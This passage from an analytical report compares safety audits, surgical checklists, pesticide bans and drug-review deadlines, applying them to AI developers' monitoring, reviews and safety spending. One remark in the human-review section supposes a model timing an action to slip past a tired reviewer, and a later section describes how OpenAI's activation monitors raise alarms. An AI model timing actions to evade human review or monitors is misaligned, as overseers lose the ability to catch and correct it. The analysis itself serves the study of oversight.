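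The researchers applied a reform to a random half of 473 plants for two years. They assigned an auditor to each plant by lottery and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

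False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator can have a plant's electricity cut off, and it reserves its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the reform, so the improvement came from the terms of the work and not from hiring better auditors.

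In the other experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it concentrates on suspected offenders. Half of the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own. In simulations based on the experiment, the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though its information about the plants was poor.

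This seems to conflict with the American studies, in which random inspections reduced injuries. The results probably differ because extra inspections added less in Gujarat, where they supplemented a system that already concentrated on the worst plants. In California, the comparison firms had gone at least two years without an inspection, so the study measured something close to the value of a first visit.

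The two Gujarat trials suggest that an organisation that already has many reviews would gain more from improving reviewers' incentives than from ordering more reviews. But the trials do not compare these options directly, since auditors and government inspectors do different jobs, and the better audits also cost more. Plants outside the reform reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, little more than half the fee in the reform, and the repeat readings cost extra.

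Nobody can tell which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced it as a package. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a better-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor the plant could dismiss would still have a reason to be lenient.

The reform also relied on a regulator that could punish polluters. Better audits increase the detection rate, but plants clean up only if they expect someone to act on the results. Industry sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them. The International Growth Centre's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* reports that the regulator later issued new guidelines based on the findings.

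A developer that chooses its own outside testers has some of the same conflict of interest as the plants in Gujarat. A regulator or a jointly funded body could assign the testers instead, and a second team could repeat a random sample of their tests. This would probably cost more per test, but given the Gujarat results, it is a better first use of money than paying for more tests by testers the developer chose.

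### Surgical checklists

Surgical checklists resemble the sign-off before an AI launch because a team must go through a list of questions before it proceeds. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items and is meant to improve communication and make care more consistent. Researchers have tested it in several ways, with very different results.

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Hospitals around the world then adopted the checklist. When Ontario encouraged all its hospitals to use it, *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) used this policy to measure the checklist's effect in ordinary practice.

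Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a stepped-wedge trial in Norway. In this design, every unit starts without the procedure being tested, and the units adopt it in random order. During the rollout, some units have the procedure and others don't, so the researchers can separate its effect from changes that happen everywhere over time.

| Study | Comparison | Size | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
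| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, 8 hospitals | Over 7,600 patients | 11% to 7% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | Over 200,000 operations | 3.86% to 3.82% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | Stepped wedge, 5 specialties in 2 hospitals | 4,475 operations | 19.9% to 11.5% | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) |

The 2009 study found the largest fall in deaths, but it compared outcomes before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, so other changes in the meantime could have contributed. Outcomes improved even though teams did not complete every item. As Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes, this led to a debate about whether the checklist itself or a change in hospital culture had made the difference.

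The Ontario study was large enough to rule out a halving of deaths. Its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of 3%, so the checklist could still have had a modest benefit. The researchers compared only the three months before adoption with the three months after, which gave teams little time to change how they worked. Many teams may also not have used the checklist properly. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted hospitals' self-reported compliance.

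The Norwegian trial has the best design of the three. However, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, points out that the trial's analysis excluded the 25.6% of operations in the checklist phase where staff had not followed the checklist. If staff skipped it in the most difficult cases, the exclusion made the checklist look better than it was. But the exclusion probably does not explain the whole effect. If the excluded operations had complications at the old rate of 19.9%, the rate for the whole checklist phase would still be about 13.7%. The groups also differed in their mix of specialties, and the checklist group had more emergency surgery, which would tend to make the checklist look worse.

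The same review describes a trial that randomised 700 patients in an Indian hospital. Deaths, bleeding and wound complications fell with the checklist, but the overall complication rate did not change. The same surgical teams treated both groups and knew which patients were in each, so they may have changed how they treated everyone.

*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that deaths after surgery in Scotland fell by 36.6% in relative terms. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such trend, so a general improvement in hospitals is a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and the study cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

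These results are consistent with a procedure that reduces complications when teams use it properly but does much less when a mandate leads them to just tick boxes. The evidence on deaths is weaker. An AI company that counts completed sign-offs may know as little about whether its procedure works as a hospital that reports full compliance. The company could find out by using the Norwegian design, with a lottery to decide which research groups get a new monitor first.

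### People checking AI output

In many AI safety procedures, a person reviews a system's output and approves or rejects it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for such oversight and concludes from earlier research that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. It also warns that human oversight can make a faulty system seem acceptable. If this is right, an ineffective review can do harm by encouraging a deployment that managers would otherwise have refused.

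Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and to worsen them when the AI was better. Reviewers seem able to correct a system in work they know well, but seem to have trouble judging when to overrule a system that is usually right. If so, human review will become less useful as systems improve, unless reviewers get better tools.

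An experiment on breast X-rays shows how strongly reviewers can defer to suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 scans in the main test. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. If the figures for wrong suggestions were detection rates, only the most experienced group would narrowly clear the 43% threshold in the earlier worked example.

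Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) randomised 44 doctors who had all completed a course on AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice on all six cases, and the other received advice with deliberate errors on three. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower overall. Since half of its advice was sound, the drop in the three flawed cases was probably about twice as large.

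Changing how people review may improve detection. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but people liked them less. They also take longer, which adds process overhead.

Both medical experiments used many more errors than a reviewer would normally see. Someone who approves a coding agent's actions may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one, and will probably pay less attention as the day goes on. The researchers also didn't plant their errors in ways meant to outwit reviewers, whereas a model trying to get something past a reviewer could wait until the reviewer was less attentive. The experiments may therefore overstate how often reviewers would catch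 the problems that matter most to a frontier developer.

### A trial of access to language models

One recent trial bears on the value of restricting access to AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and frontier language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) off. The other 76 had only the internet.

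Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The trial is too imprecise to show whether denying everyone access to these models would prevent many successes or none. The point estimate implies that it would prevent none, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, language models would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, and withholding them would prevent about 60% of successes.

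The researchers had expected many more successes. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some other results favoured language models. People with access did better in four of the five tasks, although no difference was statistically significant in the full sample. They succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis added afterwards estimated that access raised success in a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

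The models were less helpful because they often gave wrong sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used language models more did no better on the cell task than those who used them less.

These results are already out of date as a guide to the best available systems. Most of the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors of this kind and that people will get better at using them, and they caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A developer deciding whether to restrict a model in late 2026 would need a new trial of that model, with enough participants or easy enough tasks to produce more successes.

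The trial also tested a stricter restriction than any single developer could impose. The researchers blocked every known language model for the control group during laboratory hours, but people who lose access to one company's model can try another's. This switching would reduce whatever benefit the trial measured. The trial measured skill rather than harm, and the harm a restriction averts depends on how many people would try to misuse that skill.

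The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. The researchers reduced the risk of bias by registering their main outcome in advance and having staff judge the samples without knowing which group each came from.

### Why deployment decisions rarely get a trial

A regulator that cannot visit every workplace can choose which ones to inspect by lottery at little extra cost. Developers can seldom randomize deployment decisions this way, because each makes only a few major releases a year, far fewer than a trial of rare harms would need, and each release usually affects all of a developer's customers at once.

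The groups are also hard to keep apart. Hong and colleagues could enforce their restriction because participants worked in a supervised laboratory on devices that the researchers controlled. Outside a laboratory, people without access can use another supplier or borrow a colleague's account. The victims may also belong to neither group. If a developer gave a random half of its customers unrestricted access and one of them attacked a hospital, comparing harm to the customers would miss the damage.

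The ethical objection to randomising deployment is strongest for the most dangerous models. It would be wrong to give a random half of applicants a model that might help with a mass attack. Researchers can more easily offer people an extra protection, so they tend to test procedures even where a ban is the obvious alternative. In Sri Lanka, for instance, researchers randomly chose which villages received lockable pesticide boxes, but the bans on the most dangerous pesticides applied nationwide.

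Internal process therefore has more experimental support partly because it is easier to study. Ranking safety measures by their number of trials would put inspections and checklists above restrictions, even if restrictions worked better. The trials also concern fairly common harms, such as workplace injuries and surgical complications, where a modest percentage reduction is valuable. If a procedure reduced the chance of a catastrophe by only 9%, a developer might still need to restrict the system.

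Developers could randomise some less dangerous deployment decisions. For example, if more security firms applied for a restricted model than the developer could supervise, the developer could choose by lottery which firms got access first. Comparing the firms that had access with those still waiting would show what the waiting firms lost through the delay, and perhaps how often ordinary misuse occurred. It would show much less about the rare, severe misuse that the restriction was meant to prevent.

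## Observation of other industries: procedures, product bans and approval deadlines

Restrictions are rarely tested in trials, so most evidence on them comes from observing what happened after somebody imposed one. This evidence is weaker because other things change at the same time, but it covers national bans and shows how well procedures work after many years, which a short trial cannot show.

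### Pesticides in rural Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka offers the closest thing to a direct comparison because it has tried both a household precaution and product bans to prevent pesticide suicides. In 1995 its suicide rate was 47 per 100,000 people, one of the highest in the world, and about 80% of suicides involved pesticides. Many small farmers keep pesticides at home, and most self-poisoning in the region is impulsive, so a barrier that delays access might save lives.

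The World Health Organization and the pesticide industry promoted lockable storage boxes. *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning* (Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of them in 180 villages with about 224,000 people. A computer assigned half the villages to receive boxes, which went to 20,457 households that farmed or kept pesticides. Staff checked after two weeks that the boxes were in place, then left almost all the households alone apart from posters and reminders at farmers' meetings. For three years, researchers who didn't know which villages had boxes collected self-poisoning cases from hospitals, police and coroners.

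The villages with boxes had 293 poisonings per 100,000 people per year, and the others had 318. After statistical adjustment, the ratio of the two rates was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.08). The boxes may have prevented up to a fifth of poisonings or none at all, but they are very unlikely to have achieved the one-third reduction that the researchers designed the trial to detect.

A likelier explanation for the result than neglect of the boxes is that the people at risk lived in these households and could find the key, or could get pesticides from a shop. Neglect probably doesn't explain it, because most households with pesticides used a lock at least sometimes. After three years, 61% of surveyed households in the villages with boxes still stored pesticides, and 53% locked them up at least sometimes. That is about seven in eight of the households with pesticides, compared with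 one in ten in the other villages. The boxes also worked no better in the first year than in the third.

Between 1984 and 1997, Sri Lanka's pesticide regulator banned imports of the most toxic products. *The impact of pesticide regulations on suicide in Sri Lanka* (Gunnell, Fernando and colleagues, 2007) reports that the suicide rate rose eightfold from 1950 to 1995 and then halved by 2005. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* reports that from 2008 to 2011 the regulator phased out three more pesticides, which had caused 75% of the fatal pesticide poisonings in a large hospital study.

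Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, used police records to study the second round. They projected the 2001 to 2010 trend forward and compared it with the deaths that followed.

| Suicides in 2015 | Compared with the earlier trend | Difference in deaths (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| By pesticide | 51% lower | 937 fewer (574 to 1,389) |
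| By other methods | 23% higher | 394 more (188 to 578) |
| All | 14% lower | 495 fewer (191 to 828) |

The rows come from separate statistical models, so they don't add up exactly. The paper's text also gives a larger rise in deaths by other methods (645) than its table does.

Knipe and colleagues call the shift to other methods modest because the rate for those methods rose by only 2% between 2011 and 2015. The rise looks larger when measured against the earlier trend. By the table's figures, it offset a little under half of the fall in pesticide deaths. Some of the rise may have had other causes, but counting only pesticide deaths would credit the bans with saving almost twice as many lives as the total for all methods supports.

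Other changes could also have reduced the deaths. Total pesticide use fell from 2010, but it partly recovered in 2013 while deaths kept falling. Unemployment declined and health care improved. Knipe and colleagues argue that neither could have caused such a sudden drop. But the drop wasn't very sudden, since pesticide suicides were 10% below the trend in 2011, 28% below in 2012 and 41% below in 2013. This gradual decline is consistent with both a phased ban and slow social change. In an alternative analysis with only the years before 2008 as the baseline, pesticide suicides were already 23% below the trend in 2008, when the restrictions had barely begun.

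The first round raises similar doubts. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975-2012* found that rates among people aged 17 to 25 began to fall in the early 1980s, long before the regulator had finished banning the most toxic class. Rates did not fall in every age group until that ban was complete. *Policymaking ‘under the radar’* mentions better transport and medical care as possible causes, but reports that regulation was more strongly linked to the decline over 30 years than employment, divorce, civil conflict or overall pesticide use.

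A time series from one country is weak evidence, as Knipe and colleagues say, but the pattern for pesticide deaths mostly holds elsewhere. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a review of research from 15 countries, found that pesticide suicides fell in 19 of 23 studies. The results for all suicides are less consistent. *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* reports falls in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Colombia, no change in India and mixed results in richer countries. The bans probably saved many lives in Sri Lanka, though the exact number is uncertain.

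The pesticide bans also seem to have cost little. Rice yields rose over the period that Knipe and colleagues studied. Pearson and colleagues cite an estimate that pesticide regulation in Sri Lanka saved 93,000 lives over 20 years with little if any effect on farm output. The regulator banned only a few products, and farmers could use others instead.

A locked box is very different from a company's internal review, so these studies do not show that restrictions work better than procedures in general. Thousands of households had to operate the boxes every day, the boxes produced no information about the hazard, and nobody could have used them to stop a sale. A closer AI counterpart to the boxes would be asking every customer to keep a powerful model away from the wrong employees. The pesticide maker's equivalent of an internal review is toxicity testing before sale, which these studies did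 not compare with a ban.

The bans themselves depended on a kind of review. The regulator chose the three pesticides because of their part in suicides over the previous five to ten years, which it knew from records of which pesticides people had taken. Without those records, it would have had to guess or ban far more products, which would have cost farmers much more.

The two sets of results also measure different things. The trial counted all poisonings, fatal or not, and included too few deaths to compare (47 from pesticides in the villages with boxes and 38 in the others). The studies of bans counted deaths. Removing the most toxic products can save lives without preventing any attempts, because more people survive them. The trial also began as the second round of bans was taking effect, so it measured the added benefit of boxes in a country that was already removing its worst pesticides.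 The comparison still supports removing a hazard rather than relying on users' daily care, as the hierarchy of hazard controls would predict.

### Safety clutter

Procedures inside companies can also lose their value by piling up. Researchers call the result safety clutter. A position paper from RMIT, an Australian university, quotes Rae and colleagues, who define clutter as procedures, documents, roles and activities that people perform in the name of safety but that don't make the work itself safer.

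Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish two things that organisations tend to confuse. Safety work is any activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as an audit or a training course. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance, and that preventing injury is only part of its purpose. An audit can reassure managers or satisfy a customer even if it makes nobody safer. Counts of safety activity, such as OpenAI's figures for safety workweeks, measure safety work but don't measure the safety of work.

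In *What is safety clutter?*, an episode of their podcast, the researchers say they identify clutter by considering whether an activity contributes to safety (contribution), how confident people are that it does (confidence) and whether they agree about it (consensus). Much of the clutter comes from duplication, when two activities do the same job, or from generalisation, when an organisation extends a rule for one dangerous task to many others. Over-specification, when a task is set out in more detail than it needs, also adds clutter.

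In the same episode, Drew Rae says that if two activities perform the same function, at least one of them is unnecessary. This claim is too strong for safety checks, since two reviews that miss different defects catch more together than either does alone. A company therefore needs to know whether its reviews miss the same defects before it drops one as a duplicate.

Clutter accumulates because organisations add procedures more easily than they remove them. *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, a page from the safety software supplier myosh, quotes the research as finding that none of the organisations studied demanded evidence before adding an activity. Removing one is harder because a manager who drops a check may get the blame for the next accident, while few people blame a manager for having one check too many. According to the same page, even deliberate attempts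 to simplify tend to produce more clutter. For example, a company might merge five short forms into one long form that everybody has to complete.

AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports similar problems in construction firms, which often respond to a serious event with a blanket requirement that applies far beyond the work where the event happened. Some firms kept rules out of habit after the work had changed. Others relied on mistaken assumptions, such as the belief that the rate of all recordable injuries indicates the risk of serious ones. An AI company could make the same mistake by judging the risk of a catastrophe from the number of minor policy violations.

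Suppose a coding agent with internet access leaks some data, and the company responds by requiring a second person to approve every agent session. If staff start 1,000 sessions a week and each approval takes three minutes, approvals take 50 hours a week. If only 5% of sessions have internet access, 47.5 of those hours go to sessions that could not have caused this leak. The approvers also see 19 harmless sessions for every risky one, which makes it harder to stay alert. Requiring approval only for sessions with internet access would take 2.5 hours a week and probably catch more leaks.

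How much clutter reduces firms' safety is much less certain. Confidence and consensus are opinions, and people may be wrong about which checks matter. A check against a rare disaster almost never finds anything, so the staff who perform it can easily come to see it as pointless. A developer that removed the procedures its staff considered useless might lose its protection against the worst outcomes. A better test would be to plant a few known defects and consider removing any check that misses all of them.

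RMIT also cites safety researcher Sidney Dekker's claim that safety outcomes in many settings have not improved in line with the growth in procedures. Widespread clutter could explain this, but so could diminishing returns, in which case the early procedures are still worth keeping.

### Reviews with a deadline

A useful procedure can also become less effective when time runs short. The United States has set deadlines for drug reviews since 1992, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained the power to collect large fees from drug companies and agreed in return to decide faster. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, though no law required it to meet the deadlines. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by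 Congress*.

In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined whether drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline were less safe. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label. In the original figures, 14% of drugs approved near a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

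The FDA disputed the data, and one of its economists, Clark Nardinelli, wrote to the journal. Daniel Carpenter accepted some of the agency's corrections and admitted he had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many. He then published his data with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not yet reviewed them.

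The ratio between the groups was almost five before the correction and three after it. The corrected percentages imply about 13 problem drugs near the deadlines and 11 among the rest, so a few errors can change the ratio substantially. A standard calculation on these counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 1.4 to 6.5. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

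Drugs were not randomly assigned to be approved near a deadline, so the groups may also have differed from the start. Reviewers probably take longer over drugs with unclear evidence, and those drugs might have had more problems no matter how long the FDA had to review them. Drugs approved after a missed deadline would make a better comparison, because many of them were also difficult cases but reviewers no longer had a deadline to meet. There would be few of them, though, if the FDA usually met its deadlines.

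If the deadlines did cause the difference, reviewers may have missed problems because they had too little time, which lowers the detection rate. Or they may have noticed signs of a problem and approved the drug anyway because they could not investigate further before the deadline, which lowers the chance of follow-up. More staff would help with the first problem, but the second requires a rule that postpones the decision while a question is unresolved.

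Rushing could cancel the value of a review. In the earlier worked example, a clean result lowers the chance of a serious defect from 10% to 3.4%. If rushing made defects three times as common among the systems that passed, the chance would be back at about 10%, the same as before the review.

An AI developer that has announced a launch date puts its reviewers under similar pressure, as OpenAI did when it compressed its testing of GPT-4o. Unlike the FDA, the developer sets its own date, so it could announce the launch only after the review is complete, or begin a staged release on the planned date. Both options involve some delay. The drug deadlines also got useful drugs to patients sooner, a benefit that the comparison of safety problems leaves out. The comparison therefore shows only that faster reviews may reduce safety, not that the deadlines did more harm than good.

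### The range of costs within a category

Knowing whether a measure is an internal process or a deployment decision may not help much in predicting how much risk it reduces per dollar. Health economists have found that cost-effectiveness varies very widely within broad categories of safety measures. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) converted published estimates for 587 measures in the United States to net cost per year of life saved. The median was $42,000.

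| Category | Median cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |

The category matters, since the median cost per life-year for toxin control is nearly 150 times the median for medicine. But costs vary far more within toxin control, where Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, notes a range from measures that save more money than they cost to one priced at $99 billion per life-year. Within injury reduction, seat belts on school buses cost about $2.8 million per life-year, according to a summary by Tengs for the think tank NCPA. That is as much as the median toxin control measure and almost 60 times the median for injury reduction, so someone who chose injury reduction for its low median could still spend the money badly.

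Heinzerling wrote mainly to criticise how people used these figures. In a follow-up study, Tengs and John Graham claimed that moving money from expensive measures to cheap ones could save 60,200 more lives a year in the United States. Heinzerling found that government agencies had never adopted many of the expensive measures, so there was no money to move from them. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the first study were toxin controls, and no agency had adopted any of those nine.

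This is a serious objection to the claim about wasted money, but it matters less for somebody choosing among options, who needs to know what a measure would cost before adopting it and has good reason to reject a very expensive one. Heinzerling also points out that Tengs and Graham sometimes counted the same measure several times because different analysts had priced it differently. This matters more here because it means part of the range reflects disagreement among analysts. The estimates also leave out benefits other than lives saved, which probably makes some environmental measures look worse than they are.

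Product bans vary in the same way. The follow-up study included 31 proposed bans on asbestos products. The US Environmental Protection Agency never imposed ten of them, and a court overturned the rest, partly because it disagreed with the agency's analysis of costs and benefits. Sri Lanka's pesticide bans seem to have saved many lives at little cost to farmers. A ban prevents harm cheaply when a few products cause most of it and good substitutes exist, but it becomes expensive as the remaining uses get safer or harder to replace.

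Tengs and colleagues did not sort their measures into procedures and restrictions, so their figures cannot show which group has the better median. Even if AI companies had such a median, they would make better spending decisions by comparing specific options, such as a monitor for agents with internet access and a rule that denies agents that access.

### Differences between these hazards and AI

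A pesticide's toxicity doesn't change after approval, so Sri Lanka's regulator could study which products caused the deaths, ban them and expect the bans to remain relevant. AI developers replace their models within months, and each new model may have new abilities. A ban on a named model soon becomes obsolete, so a lasting restriction has to cover a capability or a use, which is harder to define than a chemical. Procedures also become obsolete faster in AI than in construction. A test designed for chatbots may be of little use for assessing agents that work unsupervised for days, but staff may keep running it.

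Sri Lanka could also enforce its bans at the border, because they covered imports and applied to every supplier. If an AI developer withdraws only its own model, users can switch to another supplier far more easily. Farmers switched to products that were less dangerous to people, but a user who loses access to one AI model may find another with the same dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards.

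The evidence on bans also relied on death counts. The police recorded suicides by method for decades, so researchers could estimate how many deaths the bans prevented and how many people turned to other methods. AI has no comparable record, and victims of some harms, such as fraud, may never learn that a model was involved. Without counts by cause, a developer cannot tell which few uses account for most of the harm, so it cannot easily copy the narrow bans that worked at low cost.

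Studies like these also need many years of data. Knipe and colleagues had ten years of data from before the bans and five from after them, and the drug study covered 13 years of approvals. Few AI models stay in use that long, so to learn from a restriction, a developer would have to apply it to several successive models and record the same outcomes each time, even though every new model changes the risk and the number of users.

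## What AI organisations report spending, and what audits find

Nobody can yet measure the harm that AI safety measures prevent, but in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish some figures on the resources they put into safety. The figures use different units and mostly cover internal safety processes.

### Computing power at OpenAI

The most precise figure is OpenAI's August 2026 estimate that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running a model to produce output) it monitors. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power to update the model, so the 20% doesn't apply to a whole training run, let alone to all of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI's post doesn't give monitored inference's share of the company's total computing power, but monitoring would add 10% to that total if the share were half and 2% if it were a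 tenth.

The computing overhead probably depends on how many alarms the system raises. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. In an invented example, the detectors add 2% to a workload, 6% of the activity goes to the investigators, and investigating it takes three times the computing power that produced it. The overhead is then 2% + 18% = 20%. If only 3% went to the investigators, it would be 11%. This may be why OpenAI finds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads. Less sensitive detectors would reduce the overhead but miss more suspicious activity.

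The estimate includes the cost of detection but not the cost of acting on an alarm. For the most serious alarms, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. On 20 September, staff were slow to stop the work after an early alarm, and more spending on detectors would not have shortened that delay.

OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike the cost of care in Shavell's model, the expense therefore won't discourage risky use by customers.

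OpenAI's research chief gave MIT Technology Review a broader figure in September 2026, saying that 5 to 10% of compute had moved to safety work. Chief executive Sam Altman had already said, in remarks quoted by thezvi, that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. If the 5 to 10% includes monitoring, as Altman's description suggests, it overlaps with the 20%, and adding the two would count some compute twice.

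A pledge of computing power is weaker evidence of safety spending than a record of its use. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives turned down the team's requests for computing power, which held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained after resigning that safety had come second to products.

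When a developer restricts a model, the computing power this frees doesn't necessarily go to safety. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI limited its Astra model to more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models but rose by 17.2% for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

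Researchers at the same company used the chips for other work, so the restriction cost less than the fall in Astra's allocation suggests. The cost is the difference in value between the Astra work and the work they did instead. The risk reduction may also be smaller than it looks, depending on how dangerous the other models were.

### Staff at Anthropic

Anthropic has mostly reported its effort in staff numbers. It moved about 150 product engineers to safety work in August 2026. In a November essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a similar move of more than 100 other technical staff and a delay to the company's next large training run.

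News reports differ on where these staff came from. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, wrote that the more than 100 employees worked on reinforcement learning, pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and inference. But Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, wrote that those backgrounds belonged mainly to "dozens" of employees whom Anthropic had already moved, and that the more than 100 were a later, additional group that included some senior technical leaders.

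The difference matters because moving someone to the safety team also takes a worker from another team. Taking an engineer from a consumer product delays that product, while taking one from pretraining may also slow the development of more dangerous models. In the second case, a staffing change that looks like internal process also reduces the company's risky activity.

Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of effort, since AI agents do a growing share of research. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If agent use varies as much among Anthropic's staff, the amount of work moved by reassigning 100 people could vary widely, depending on who they are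 and how much computing power they bring.

According to Mathur, Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei described that scale as representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. This count is closer to a measure of risk reduction than headcount is, but it doesn't measure how many of the issues an attacker could have used or how many remain. A single flaw that exposed a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could matter more than thousands of minor ones.

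| Figure | Date | What it measures | Source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% | August 2026 | Cost of monitoring, relative to the inference compute monitored | OpenAI | Share of all compute monitored; detection rate |
| 5 to 10% | September 2026 | Compute moved to safety work | MIT Technology Review | Absolute amount; harm averted |
| 77% rise | January to September 2026 | Documented workweeks on safety and alignment | OpenAI | Number of workweeks at the start |
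| $4 million to $15 million | August 2026 | Outside estimate of the compute cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack | Fortune (2026) | Actual total; staff time |
| About 150 | August 2026 | Product engineers moved to safety work | Anthropic | Value of the work they left; harm averted |
| More than 100 | November 2026 | Further technical staff moved | Mathur | Agreed account of their former teams; harm averted |
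| More than 18,000 | November 2026 | Internal security issues fixed | Mathur | Severity; cost of finding and fixing them |

### From spending to yield

None of these figures shows how much risk is reduced per dollar, because none comes with an estimate of the harm averted. They also leave out some costs. If Anthropic reassigns 100 engineers, their salaries don't change, so the cost is the value of the work they would otherwise have done. Anthropic may know roughly what that value is, but outsiders don't.

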